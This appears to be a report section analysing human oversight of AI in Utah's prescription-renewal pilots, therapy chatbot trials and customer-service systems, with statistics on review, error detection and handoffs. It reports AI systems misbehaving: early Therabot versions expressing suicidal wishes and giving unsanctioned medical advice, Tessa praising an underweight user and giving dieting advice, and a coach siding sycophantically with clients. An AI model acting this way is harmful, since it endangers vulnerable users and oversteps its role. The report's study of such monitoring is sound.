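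The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wanted the state to suspend the pilot because they believed that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. They also complained that they had heard of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. That answers the objection only for the first stage, and the later stages are the purpose of the pilot. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

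### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

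The rise from 91% to 97% offers limited reassurance because, as described, a second doctor examined only the cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the approval figure but never lower it. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of the renewals that the first had approved, so the figure would probably have been lower if approval from both doctors had been required instead of from either one.

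Applied to 100 requests, the figures look roughly like this:

| AI system's decision | Doctors' verdict | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 2 |
| Send to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Send to a doctor | Doctor found this overly cautious | 9 |

According to these doctors, the system therefore erred more often on the side of caution. But they worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the system does well. The state has started an independent review.

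The doctors also judged the renewals from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about dizziness, a reviewer who sees only its notes may not know that the patient faints. A reviewer with the full medical record could notice more. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), the state considered whether the pilot should require access to existing health records. In Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, gives the example of an abnormal laboratory result that would lead a doctor to adjust the medicine.

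The agreement lists measures for the company to track, such as how often doctors and the AI agree, but sets no score that the system must reach before the next stage. Officials told the board that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety". Without a set number, nobody outside the office can tell whether 91% is high enough. The officials may decide wisely, but they will have to decide after seeing the results, while a company waits for permission. The state has not rushed, since Doctronic was still in the first stage in early November 2026.

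### What a clean record proves

A pilot's first stage with no harmful prescriptions is good news, but it is weaker evidence of safety than many people would expect. If the true rate of harmful prescriptions is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, a system would get through 100 patients without a harmful prescription 37% of the time.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

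(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is approximately 3/*n*

The 3 in this rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3. The same rule gave the upper limit for failures of the mental-health chatbot Ash. After 100 cases without a harmful prescription, the 95% upper bound is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but at 0.6%, a service with 50,000 patients would give 300 of them a harmful prescription.

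The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If she notices only a share *d* of them, she finds errors at a rate of *p* × *d*, and the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). The doctors in the planted-error simulation caught 25–35% of the errors. At 30%, the bounds more than triple.

| Patients without a detected error | Bound if doctors notice every error | Bound if they notice 30% |
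|---|---|---|
| 100 (end of Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 10% |
| 250 (end of Doctronic's first stage) | 1.2% | 4% |
| 500 (end of Nolla's second stage) | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1,250 (end of Doctronic's second stage) | 0.24% | 0.8% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for acne, because a doctor who checks one condition and a few creams has an easier task than one who answers messages about anything. But neither company has published how many errors its reviewers catch, and without that figure a clean record doesn't give a reliable bound on the error rate. The companies could get the figure by planting errors for reviewers to find.

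The other assumption is independence, meaning that the patients resemble those who come later and that one error does not make another more likely. Software errors tend to come in groups. If an AI system mishandles one drug interaction, it may do so for every patient who takes both drugs and for nobody else. Doctronic's list has 191 medicines, so 250 patients renewing one each would average little more than one per medicine. The common medicines would have many patients and some of the rarer ones none. A first stage without errors would then provide almost no evidence about the rarer ones. The state could address this by ending the requirement for doctors' approval separately for each medicine as its cases accumulate.

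Repeat customers add less evidence than new ones, and Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. Software changes are another problem. His co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors had found it too cautious. That may be sensible, but it would change the system under review, so at least part of the count should start again.

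After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and it had classed the known disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The lack of reported incidents reflects the AI and the doctors working together, because in this stage a doctor could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The state can judge how the AI would do alone only from its disagreements with doctors.

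### After approval ends

In the second stage, unlike the first, doctors review prescriptions after they have gone out. A doctor who finds a bad prescription can call the patient, but the patient may already have taken the medicine, so it matters how quickly the doctor reviews it. Officials told the Utah board that review would follow "soon after" the prescription.

It is also unclear how many cases doctors will read. The agreement requires them to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in the second stage. Finding no errors in 1,000 cases would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3%, but finding none in a sample of 100 would put it back at 3%.

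In the final stage, doctors would see few of the errors. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, three of them harmful, a random 10% sample would have a 27% chance of including at least one harmful renewal, and a 5% sample a 14% chance. With the 10% sample, the first harmful renewal would take nearly four months on average to reach a doctor, who might still miss it. Complaints and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner. Doctronic also plans to have an AI judge check every conversation, which could help if the judge makes different mistakes from the system it checks.

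In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The state's agreement with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Doctronic's agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the state licensing division has promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a prescription renewed by AI.

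*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for clinical AI. An important boundary on the scale separates systems that need an informed human decision in each case from systems that may act without one. Nolla crosses that boundary at its 101st patient, although a doctor still reviews every decision for another 400 patients.

Utah's officials seem to take a similar view. On 24 November 2026, they published a draft law that defines "meaningful review" much more strictly than California's AB 3030. According to Nonalgorithmic, a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and have the authority to change or reject it. It would not count as review to check a sample, check afterwards, confirm only that a form is complete, or let the output go ahead unless a clinician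 objects. AI systems that act without this review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, so the later stages of both pilots would remain experiments.

A review also would not count if the clinician was overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case. Nonalgorithmic gives no numerical limits for these conditions, and the office has invited comments before the 2027 session. If legislators keep that clause, a hospital may have to show that a doctor with 150 messages and 36 seconds for each can review the AI drafts.

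## A therapy chatbot trial in which staff read the messages

Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire ran the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies, and published the results in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. The chatbot, Therabot, answered immediately because a conversation about depression can't easily wait for someone to approve each reply. Staff read the messages afterwards and contacted participants when something went wrong. In the first stage of Utah's pilots, by contrast, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.

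### Dialogues written by hand

In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an interview on the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, described two early failures. His team first trained a model on posts from online support forums. When he told it he was depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it struggled to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. A second version, trained on videos used to train therapists, answered "mm-hmm" and soon blamed the user's parents. Clinicians were happy with about one in ten of its replies.

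The team then wrote its own training material. About 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours turning tested treatment manuals into imaginary conversations, writing both the patient's part and the ideal reply. Some of the writers were students, and a second team member checked every dialogue before it went into training. By 2022, the team judged that about 90% of the model's replies were what it wanted.

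The researchers spent two more years trying to provoke dangerous replies, for example by telling the model they wanted to lose weight. Many chatbots will help with that request even if the user is already too thin. Whenever the researchers found a fault, they added dialogues to correct it. But Therabot still composed new sentences for each user, so even with approved training dialogues, it could send replies that nobody had approved.

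### What staff read and when they stepped in

The team recruited 210 adults for the trial through online advertisements. It randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that 95% of the Therabot group used it. These users sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with the chatbot.

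Jacobson read every message during the first half of the trial, usually within about an hour, and colleagues read them too. He got little sleep, partly because some participants wrote in the middle of the night. In another podcast interview, Depresh Mode (2025), he said the team had monitored every message in near real time.

A classifier also checked for signs of crisis. Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that when it detected them, the app displayed a flashing button that could connect the user to emergency services or a crisis line, and a staff member called or texted. Therabot continued the conversation even if the user ignored the button and the calls. Jacobson preferred this because he feared that cutting people off could have serious consequences. The classifier sometimes raised false alarms, such as when someone mentioned death without intending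 to act on the thought.

| Reason staff stepped in | Times | Example | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concern | 15 | A participant expressed suicidal thoughts | Checked on the participant and offered further support |
| Inappropriate reply | 13 | Therabot advised a participant on treating symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease | Told the participant to see a doctor |

Therabot was supposed to refer medical questions to a doctor, but it gave medical advice itself, which the team had not anticipated. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable. A crisis classifier would be unlikely to flag a calm question about a rash, so if staff had read only flagged messages, they would probably have missed much of what they corrected. Participants could report errors, but someone who receives plausible medical advice may not realise that anything is wrong.

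The 13 corrections probably leave out many poor replies. Therabot's users sent about 26,000 messages, so if it answered each one once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. In the earlier evaluation, about one in ten replies had fallen short of the team's standard. The model had improved since then, but staff probably also let many mediocre replies pass and corrected only those that could do harm or went beyond Therabot's role.

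### Did the chatbot cause the improvement?

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about body image and weight by 19%. These figures compare people before and after using Therabot, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside review of the trial, gives the change in both groups on a depression scale from 0 to 27.

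| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

By week eight, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as Therabot's users. The difference between the groups was substantial, but smaller than the five points that count as a meaningful change for one patient.

A waiting list controls for recovery over time, but not for the effect of expecting help or having something to talk to. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some were receiving other treatment. In MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of a psychotherapy advocacy group objected to the comparison with people who did nothing, and to developers testing their own product. Jacobson argues that many people who need a therapist cannot get one, so no treatment is the realistic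 alternative. That is a fair reason to start with a waiting list, but a waiting list cannot show whether Therabot's training matters or whether any friendly chatbot would have helped as much.

Sharp, Torous and West (2023) recommend one solution, a "digital control group", in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*. In a trial of an eating-disorder chatbot, the control group would use a chatbot that gives advice on something else. Jacobson also wants to compare Therabot with human therapists. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review from October 2026, still calls for larger trials with active comparison groups.

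The staff's contacts with participants are unlikely to explain most of the improvement in depression. About 71 people in the Therabot group had depression. Even if all 28 interventions had gone to different people among those 71, each would have needed to improve by nearly nine extra points to produce the whole 3.5-point difference at week four (3.5 × 71 / 28). Knowing that staff were reading their messages may also have comforted participants, whether or not staff contacted them, and the trial can't separate that effect from the chatbot's.

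The trial provides much weaker evidence that Therabot would be safe without staff oversight. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, an account of a later chatbot pilot, notes that the Therabot team reported no adverse events. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be nearly 3% when none occur among 106 people, and that bound is for Therabot with staff oversight. Nobody knows what would have happened to the people who prompted the 15 safety interventions if no one had called.

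Researchers could estimate the effect of staff review by giving two groups the same chatbot and crisis software. Staff would read every message in one group and only flagged messages in the other. But serious harm is rare, so such a trial would need thousands of participants.

### The workload for a million users

Staff stepped in about once for every four participants (28 / 106 = 0.26). The table applies the trial's rates to a million users over eight weeks, assuming 30 minutes per intervention, 20 seconds to read each message and its reply, and a 40-hour work week for staff.

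| Task | Rate per participant | For a million users | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety interventions | 0.14 | 142,000 | 220 |
| Corrections | 0.12 | 123,000 | 190 |
| Reading every exchange | 247 | 247 million | 4,300 |

Reading the messages in the trial would have taken roughly 145 hours in total, which a small team can manage. At a large service, reading would take about ten times as many people as acting on what they find. A classifier that flags messages could remove most of the reading, but even with a perfect one, the service would still need about 410 people to intervene.

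These are rough estimates. The trial had only 15 safety interventions, so by chance alone the figure for a million users could plausibly be anywhere from 80,000 to 230,000. A service whose users are in better mental health would need fewer interventions.

Jacobson wants people to review only flagged messages in later versions, with less oversight as evidence of safety accumulates. Reading every message at first makes sense because it reveals which faults the flags need to cover. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in research studies, according to Valley News (2026).

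### Services that read only part

Spring Health, the mental-health company behind the VERA-MH scoring guide, used flags from the start. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 125 adults used the company's chatbot for two weeks. The company set its classifier to be highly sensitive, and a clinician read each flagged conversation within two hours. Ten participants triggered an alert, and none needed a call. One false alarm concerned a person who feared death during panic attacks.

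The lack of real emergencies is unsurprising, since the company had excluded anyone with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians in the pilot responded quickly to ten alerts, but at the same rate, a million users would trigger 80,000 in two weeks. The student pilot in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* had no alerts, so it offers even less evidence of how well the monitoring would work in a crisis.

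*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes 352,649 conversations between people who were already seeing a therapist and an AI coach run by Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists. A separate language model checks each message for danger. If the concern is mild, the coach asks whether the client is safe and suggests sources of help. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

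Therabot continues the chat instead of pausing it, and neither team has compared the two approaches. Grow Therapy's clients have a therapist who can follow up, whereas almost three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. But a client whose chat is paused overnight may have only the crisis line until the therapist is available.

The arrangement also spreads the work among people who know the clients. If safety alerts were as frequent as safety interventions were in the Therabot trial, a therapist with ten clients using the coach would receive one or two alerts in eight weeks.

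Grow Therapy's clinicians also read a selection of finished conversations. They review safety alerts first, then a sample weighted toward conversations that were unusually long or that software gave low scores, plus a random sample of unflagged ones. They found the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, so the company adjusted its thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced the interruptions without making the system worse at detecting real danger. Clinicians also noticed the coach siding with clients in conflicts with other people, a form of sycophancy that a crisis classifier would not flag.

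Scult and colleagues argue that requiring clinicians to review every reply could make the service less safe. They cite automation bias and research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. Most of them work for Grow Therapy, which would have to pay for the extra review, but the concern is reasonable. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in about once per 900 exchanges, so a reader could easily go hours without finding anything. Still, Jacobson's team found an unexpected fault by reading everything. A new service could do the same for its first few hundred users, with readers working in short shifts, and then review only flagged messages and samples.

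### Tessa and the limits of fixed replies

Reviewers can avoid much of this reading if they approve every possible reply in advance. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, originally worked this way. Its developers, who included Jacobson, wrote all the replies and the rules for choosing among them. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how they tested and corrected it.

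Approving fixed replies guarantees that someone has checked every sentence a user receives, but not that the sentence will suit the conversation. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence and offered to help her feel that way more often. The reply suited the kind of answer its writers had imagined, but it was dangerous as a response to hers.

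The team found such cases by reading transcripts every month. Over six months, seven reviewers read 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and about 105,000 messages from Tessa in 60 hours or less, which is about four seconds per user comment. They could read this fast partly because they already knew Tessa's messages. They replaced most of Tessa's general praise with neutral wording and had software detect whether a comment was positive or negative before choosing a reply. In the last 26,305 comments, they found only a few minor errors.

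The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered Tessa to the public through the company Cass. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass added a feature that generated new answers to users' questions. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

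The developers had approved a list of replies that didn't include the new answers, and the earlier trial of Tessa didn't cover them either. Sharp and colleagues warn that results from a rule-based chatbot may not apply to an AI chatbot, or even to an upgraded version of the same chatbot. Tessa kept its name and purpose, so users had no way of knowing that the safeguard was gone.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. NEDA first told Cheddar News that someone had hacked the chatbot, Tessa (*How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*). It later said that Cass had changed Tessa without telling NEDA. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said NEDA's contract included the change.

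One earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said the advice came from the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead Tessa's development, denied that her team had written it. An approved list of replies offers little protection if nobody can establish who wrote them, so the operator also needs a record of who approved each reply and when.

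A simple check could have prevented the diet advice. When a chatbot's replies are all written in advance, software can compare each outgoing message with the approved list and block anything that isn't on it. This needs no judgement about meaning, and NEDA could have required it in the contract. The same check is impossible for Therabot, which generates new replies each time.

### What Illinois and Vermont require

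Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, which goes further than requiring someone to read the messages. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 1 August 2025, as Ceriotti and Fowler note in *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*. Licensed professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they remain responsible for its output. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing.

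The law allows AI to generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations, such as exercises for a patient who is afraid of crowds, only if the licensed professional reviews and approves them. The law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. It also forbids professionals to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate directly with clients in a therapeutic way. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

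A public version of Therabot would therefore probably be illegal in Illinois, even if staff read every message within a minute. Jacobson describes what it does as therapy. Grow Therapy calls its tool a coach, but that label may not exempt it, because the law's definition of therapeutic communication includes emotional support and guidance in a professional setting.

Illinois law also bars professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this could prohibit a therapist from using software that flags suicidal thoughts and so brings the most urgent conversations to a person's attention. The law exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a general chatbot that makes no such claim may not be covered. Some people could then end up confiding in a product with less supervision than the ones Illinois prohibits.

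A Vermont law signed in June 2026, H.816, requires a licensed professional to check and approve any mental health advice written by AI before the patient sees it, Valley News reports. For a chatbot like Therabot, this could mean about 260 approvals per patient, and someone who wrote at night might have to wait until morning. Dominic Candido, a psychologist interviewed by the newspaper, might not object to the wait. He is available to his own patients for emergencies but not for questions at any hour, because he worries that constant access could make people dependent.

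## Support agents correcting a customer-service model

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service system at Airbnb in which a language model suggests replies to customers' messages and a human support agent decides what to send. Doctors who use AI-drafted messages work in much the same way, but Airbnb's agents also record what was wrong with the suggestions, and the company uses their notes to retrain the system.

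### One question through the whole process

Suppose a guest writes that her host has cancelled two days before the trip because of a burst pipe. She wants to know whether she will get the cleaning fee back and whether the company can help her find another place. (The question and the rules in this example are invented.)

The software searches the company's guides, policies and past cases. It finds a page on cancellations by hosts and another on cancellations by guests, and the model writes two replies. Reply A promises a full refund, including the cleaning fee, but doesn't address the request for another place. Reply B says the refund depends on how late the guest cancelled, which is wrong because she didn't cancel. The support agent sees both in random order and makes four judgements.

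| Step | What the agent records | What the company can improve with it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A is "significantly better" than B | The model that writes replies |
| Use | She used A and added an offer of help with rebooking. B applied the wrong policy | The model that writes replies |
| Relevance of documents | The page on hosts' cancellations was relevant, the one on guests' cancellations was not | The search and the ranking of its results |
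| Missing knowledge | The search should have found an internal page on rebooking | The search |

An AI judge then looks for conflicts between the agent's notes and the reply she sent, and human experts check a sample. An agent may prefer one reply and send the other, or call a policy irrelevant and then follow it. In this example, she might tell the guest about the rebooking help but forget to list the page it came from.

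Next, software filters out doubtful examples and retrains the search, the ranking and the reply-writing model on a mix of old and new data. The new version goes into use after tests on a fixed set of cases. If the retraining worked, the draft reply to the next guest with a burst pipe covers both the refund and the rebooking.

The second check detects contradictions, so it can miss a mistake that the agent makes consistently. If she wrongly believes that cleaning fees are non-refundable, and both her notes and her reply reflect this, the check detects no conflict and her mistake can become a training example. Automation bias makes this more likely, since a busy agent may overlook errors in a draft, as the doctors in the planted-error simulation did.

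### What the Airbnb pilot found

Forty agents who served US customers took part. They worked in a messaging channel where customers expect an answer within hours, so they had time to make notes. Each agent annotated about 11 cases a day. Together they annotated more than 5,000, which would take between two and three weeks at that rate.

The researchers compared the original system with two retrained versions. One was trained on the live notes, and the other on annotations that people had made outside live conversations, mostly in spreadsheets, as the company had done before.

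| Measure (higher is better) | Original | Retrained on offline notes | Retrained on live notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the top 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 results that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Match with the documents a person would cite | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

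The version with live notes found 11.7% more of the relevant documents than the original and scored 8.4% higher on helpfulness. In direct comparisons, people preferred its replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%. Agents' use of the suggestions rose by 4.5%, though Zhao and colleagues do not give the starting rate. Retraining took weeks, down from three months with the offline method.

Much of the improvement came from retraining on more data. The offline notes alone produced between 40% and 70% of the gain on each measure. The rest is harder to attribute because the live notes differed from the offline ones in several ways. Agents made the live notes during real work, used a better tool, and could record missing knowledge, and an AI filter removed doubtful examples.

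The filter may matter most. When the researchers switched it off, the retrieval scores fell to 0.670 and 0.394, matching the version with offline notes. The same filter might have improved the offline notes too, so the pilot can't show that correcting replies during live service is better in itself. The test cases also came from the live notes, which probably favoured the system trained on them.

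The shorter retraining time also has more than one possible cause. Airbnb automated much of the training process, which could have saved time regardless of who wrote the notes.

None of these measures shows whether customers were better off. AI judges produced the helpfulness score, and the pilot reports neither customer satisfaction nor how often customers had to write again. The effect on the agents' workload is also unclear. The median times for the four steps add up to nearly six minutes, so 11 cases a day would take about an hour, yet the agents reportedly stayed about as productive as colleagues who made no notes.

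In one smaller experiment, covering about 2,000 cases, agents made their notes either during the conversation or after it. Waiting made no real difference to the first three judgements, but for missing knowledge, reviewers' agreement with the notes fell from 76.5% to 63.9%, apparently because agents forget what they had to look up. A live-chat service could therefore ask for the missing-knowledge note during the conversation and leave the others until the customer has gone.

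In the other experiment, the researchers trained the model on replies that agents clearly preferred. Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citations got worse. When the researchers kept only the preferred replies that agents had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citations were better than at the start. An agent can prefer the friendlier of two replies without consequence, but she is responsible for the one she sends. OpenAI's April 2025 update used thumbs-up ratings from users, who have no such responsibility for the replies they rate.

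### Replaying old cases before each change

A more cautious approach is to have people decide what each failure means before changing anything. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for a financial platform, where customers ask about topics like trading fees and blocked withdrawals. Its model mostly selects from a list of approved answers, but it can also ask the customer for more information or pass the conversation to a person.

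The team uses logs of live conversations to create review queues, never to change the rules, instructions or documents directly. Reviewers work out which part of the system failed, because the obvious fix may be the wrong one. In 309 past questions, the search found the right answer among its top 50 results 97% of the time but ranked it first only 56% of the time. Replacing the language model changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the team worked on the ranking.

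Before an update goes live, software replays past cases using the new version. In one series of replays, the team kept the customers' questions, the candidate answers and the grading the same, and changed only the model's instructions. They then listed the old failures that now passed and the old successes that now failed. The team needs both lists because, if it compares only averages, an update that fixes 20 conversations and breaks eight shows up only as a net gain of 12. After three rounds of small edits, each approved by a person, the share of conversations in which every reply was correct rose from 79.0% to 83.5%.

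A team that keeps editing until the old cases pass may fit the system too closely to those cases. Wu and colleagues therefore kept another 200 conversations out of training. The better ranking and a retrained decision model together raised accuracy on these conversations from 86.5% (173 correct) to 92.5% (185 correct). The difference of 12 conversations is small, and the researchers do not claim that it is statistically significant.

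After launch, reviewers judged 1,508 conversations from the new system and 1,508 from the old one. They rated 89.5% of the new system's conversations correct, compared with 79.0% of the old system's. With samples this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the conversations came from different entry points on the platform, so the new system may have received easier questions.

Replay also has a limit that a larger sample can't remove, because the customer in an old record was responding to the old reply. If the new version asks her which withdrawal she means, the record doesn't contain her answer, so the test can show only whether the question was sensible.

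### Diagnoses that experts must confirm

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating the causes of failure. It describes a chatbot that helps scientists use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. For each poor answer, software checks whether the passages the model received were sufficient and, if not, whether the missing information was anywhere in the documents. If it was, the search failed; otherwise, someone needs to write a page. Other checks identify faulty instructions, model errors and broken tools, so each failure goes to the team that can fix it.

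An AI judge audits the diagnosis, and experts review disputed or uncertain cases. They can accept the diagnosis, correct it with an explanation, or exclude the case. If nobody answers, the case stays "uncertain".

Counting unanswered diagnoses as correct would make the software look much more accurate than it is. Suppose it sends experts 100 diagnoses, and they answer 40 and correct 12 of those. Accuracy is 88% if the 60 unanswered ones count as correct, but 70% among the answered ones. The 70% figure may also be off if experts choose to answer the cases that look odd, but it includes only diagnoses that experts reviewed.

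At first, the software could not assign a cause to 41.4% of 2,174 answers. After the researchers revised its rules, this fell to 14.2%. The drop mainly came from repairing a check that had often returned no result, so it does not prove that the new diagnoses are right. To test their accuracy, the researchers compared them with expert labels for 150 answers. The number that matched the expert labels rose from 108 to 123, and from 35 to 40 on the 52 answers kept out of the revision. About two thirds of the 150 answers had a label from only one expert.

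The team also measured how much results vary by chance. They reworded an instruction without changing its meaning and ran the diagnosis twice more. The diagnosis changed for nine of 171 answers in one run and 11 in the other, and only two answers changed in both. A developer who saw nine diagnoses change after a real edit could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the edit. The researchers accepted a change only if the cases it was meant to correct improved and a set of control cases stayed stable. They accepted three of 12 proposed changes.

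The chatbot asked users too many questions, so the team tested a new instruction by replaying 288 past requests. With one model, the chatbot asked a question in 101 replies, down from 128, but it failed to ask when it should have in nine cases, up from four. People still have to decide whether the change is worthwhile, because that depends on how much harm a wrong guess can do, which the counts don't measure.

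### What happens at a handoff

The Airbnb agents see every reply before the customer does, but most chatbots hand only some conversations to a person. This happens when the customer asks, a worker watching the conversation steps in, or software triggers the transfer. On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, one program detects signs of frustration and another checks whether the customer's request has moved beyond what the AI system can handle. On the financial platform, the language model can propose a handoff, but the decision is made by ordinary program code that counts how often the chatbot has asked for clarification and how often the customer has asked for a person, so one angry word does not necessarily trigger a transfer.

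A support agent who takes over from a chatbot needs to know what has already happened. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) compares three commercial products. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full history in the same email thread. None of the three descriptions mentions a test of whether the agent has understood the case. A summary saves reading time, but an agent who relies on it won't notice if the summary leaves out a promise the chatbot made.

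Agents on the financial platform see the conversation, the chatbot's attempted reply and the candidate answers it chose from. This lets them record the cause of the failure while they help the customer. If the right answer was on the list but ranked too low, the agent selects it, and the case becomes training data for the ranking. If nothing on the list fits, the case goes to the people who improve the search or maintain the approved answers. Someone can then write a new answer, and the team replays past cases before adding it.

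In the burst-pipe example, an agent might report that no document covers rebooking when one exists under another title. A second page would not solve this and might later contradict the first. Jiang and colleagues found that 76% of the facts the search failed to supply were already in the documents, so this kind of mistake could be common.

New pages help when the information is really missing. When the Argonne team wrote a page about AI coding assistants and gave it directly to the model, the model's use of the necessary facts rose from 7% to 20%. An unrelated page of the same length produced no such rise. But this test bypassed the search, and by the time of the paper, no new page from the process had reached the live chatbot.

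### How handoffs affect customers

The best evidence on customers comes from an experiment on Taobao in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to answer every chat themselves or to work with an AI system, which answered the simpler chats while the worker supervised it and handled other customers. One of the five researchers works for Alibaba, but the random assignment makes the main comparison fairly trustworthy.

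In the group with AI, customers rated the simpler chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, but they were not clearly more likely to contact the company again about the same problem. Workers in that group had more attention for their other customers, whose ratings rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly. Customers rated only 17% of chats.

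The researchers then matched each chat that the AI system had started with a similar one that a worker had handled from the beginning.

| What happened in the chat | Share | Length | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software passed on a request the AI system couldn't handle | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
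| A worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 percentage points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Software passed on a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | 6 percentage points higher | 0.93 lower |

(The lengths are ordinary percentages calculated from the study's logarithmic results, so they differ from those in its text.)

Handing a chat from the chatbot to a person worked well when the problem was technical. The chat took longer, but the customer was as satisfied as if a person had answered from the start. The result was much worse when the software handed off the chat only after the customer showed signs of frustration. These handoffs came late in the conversation, and the workers who took over wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handoffs, though they showed about as much empathy.

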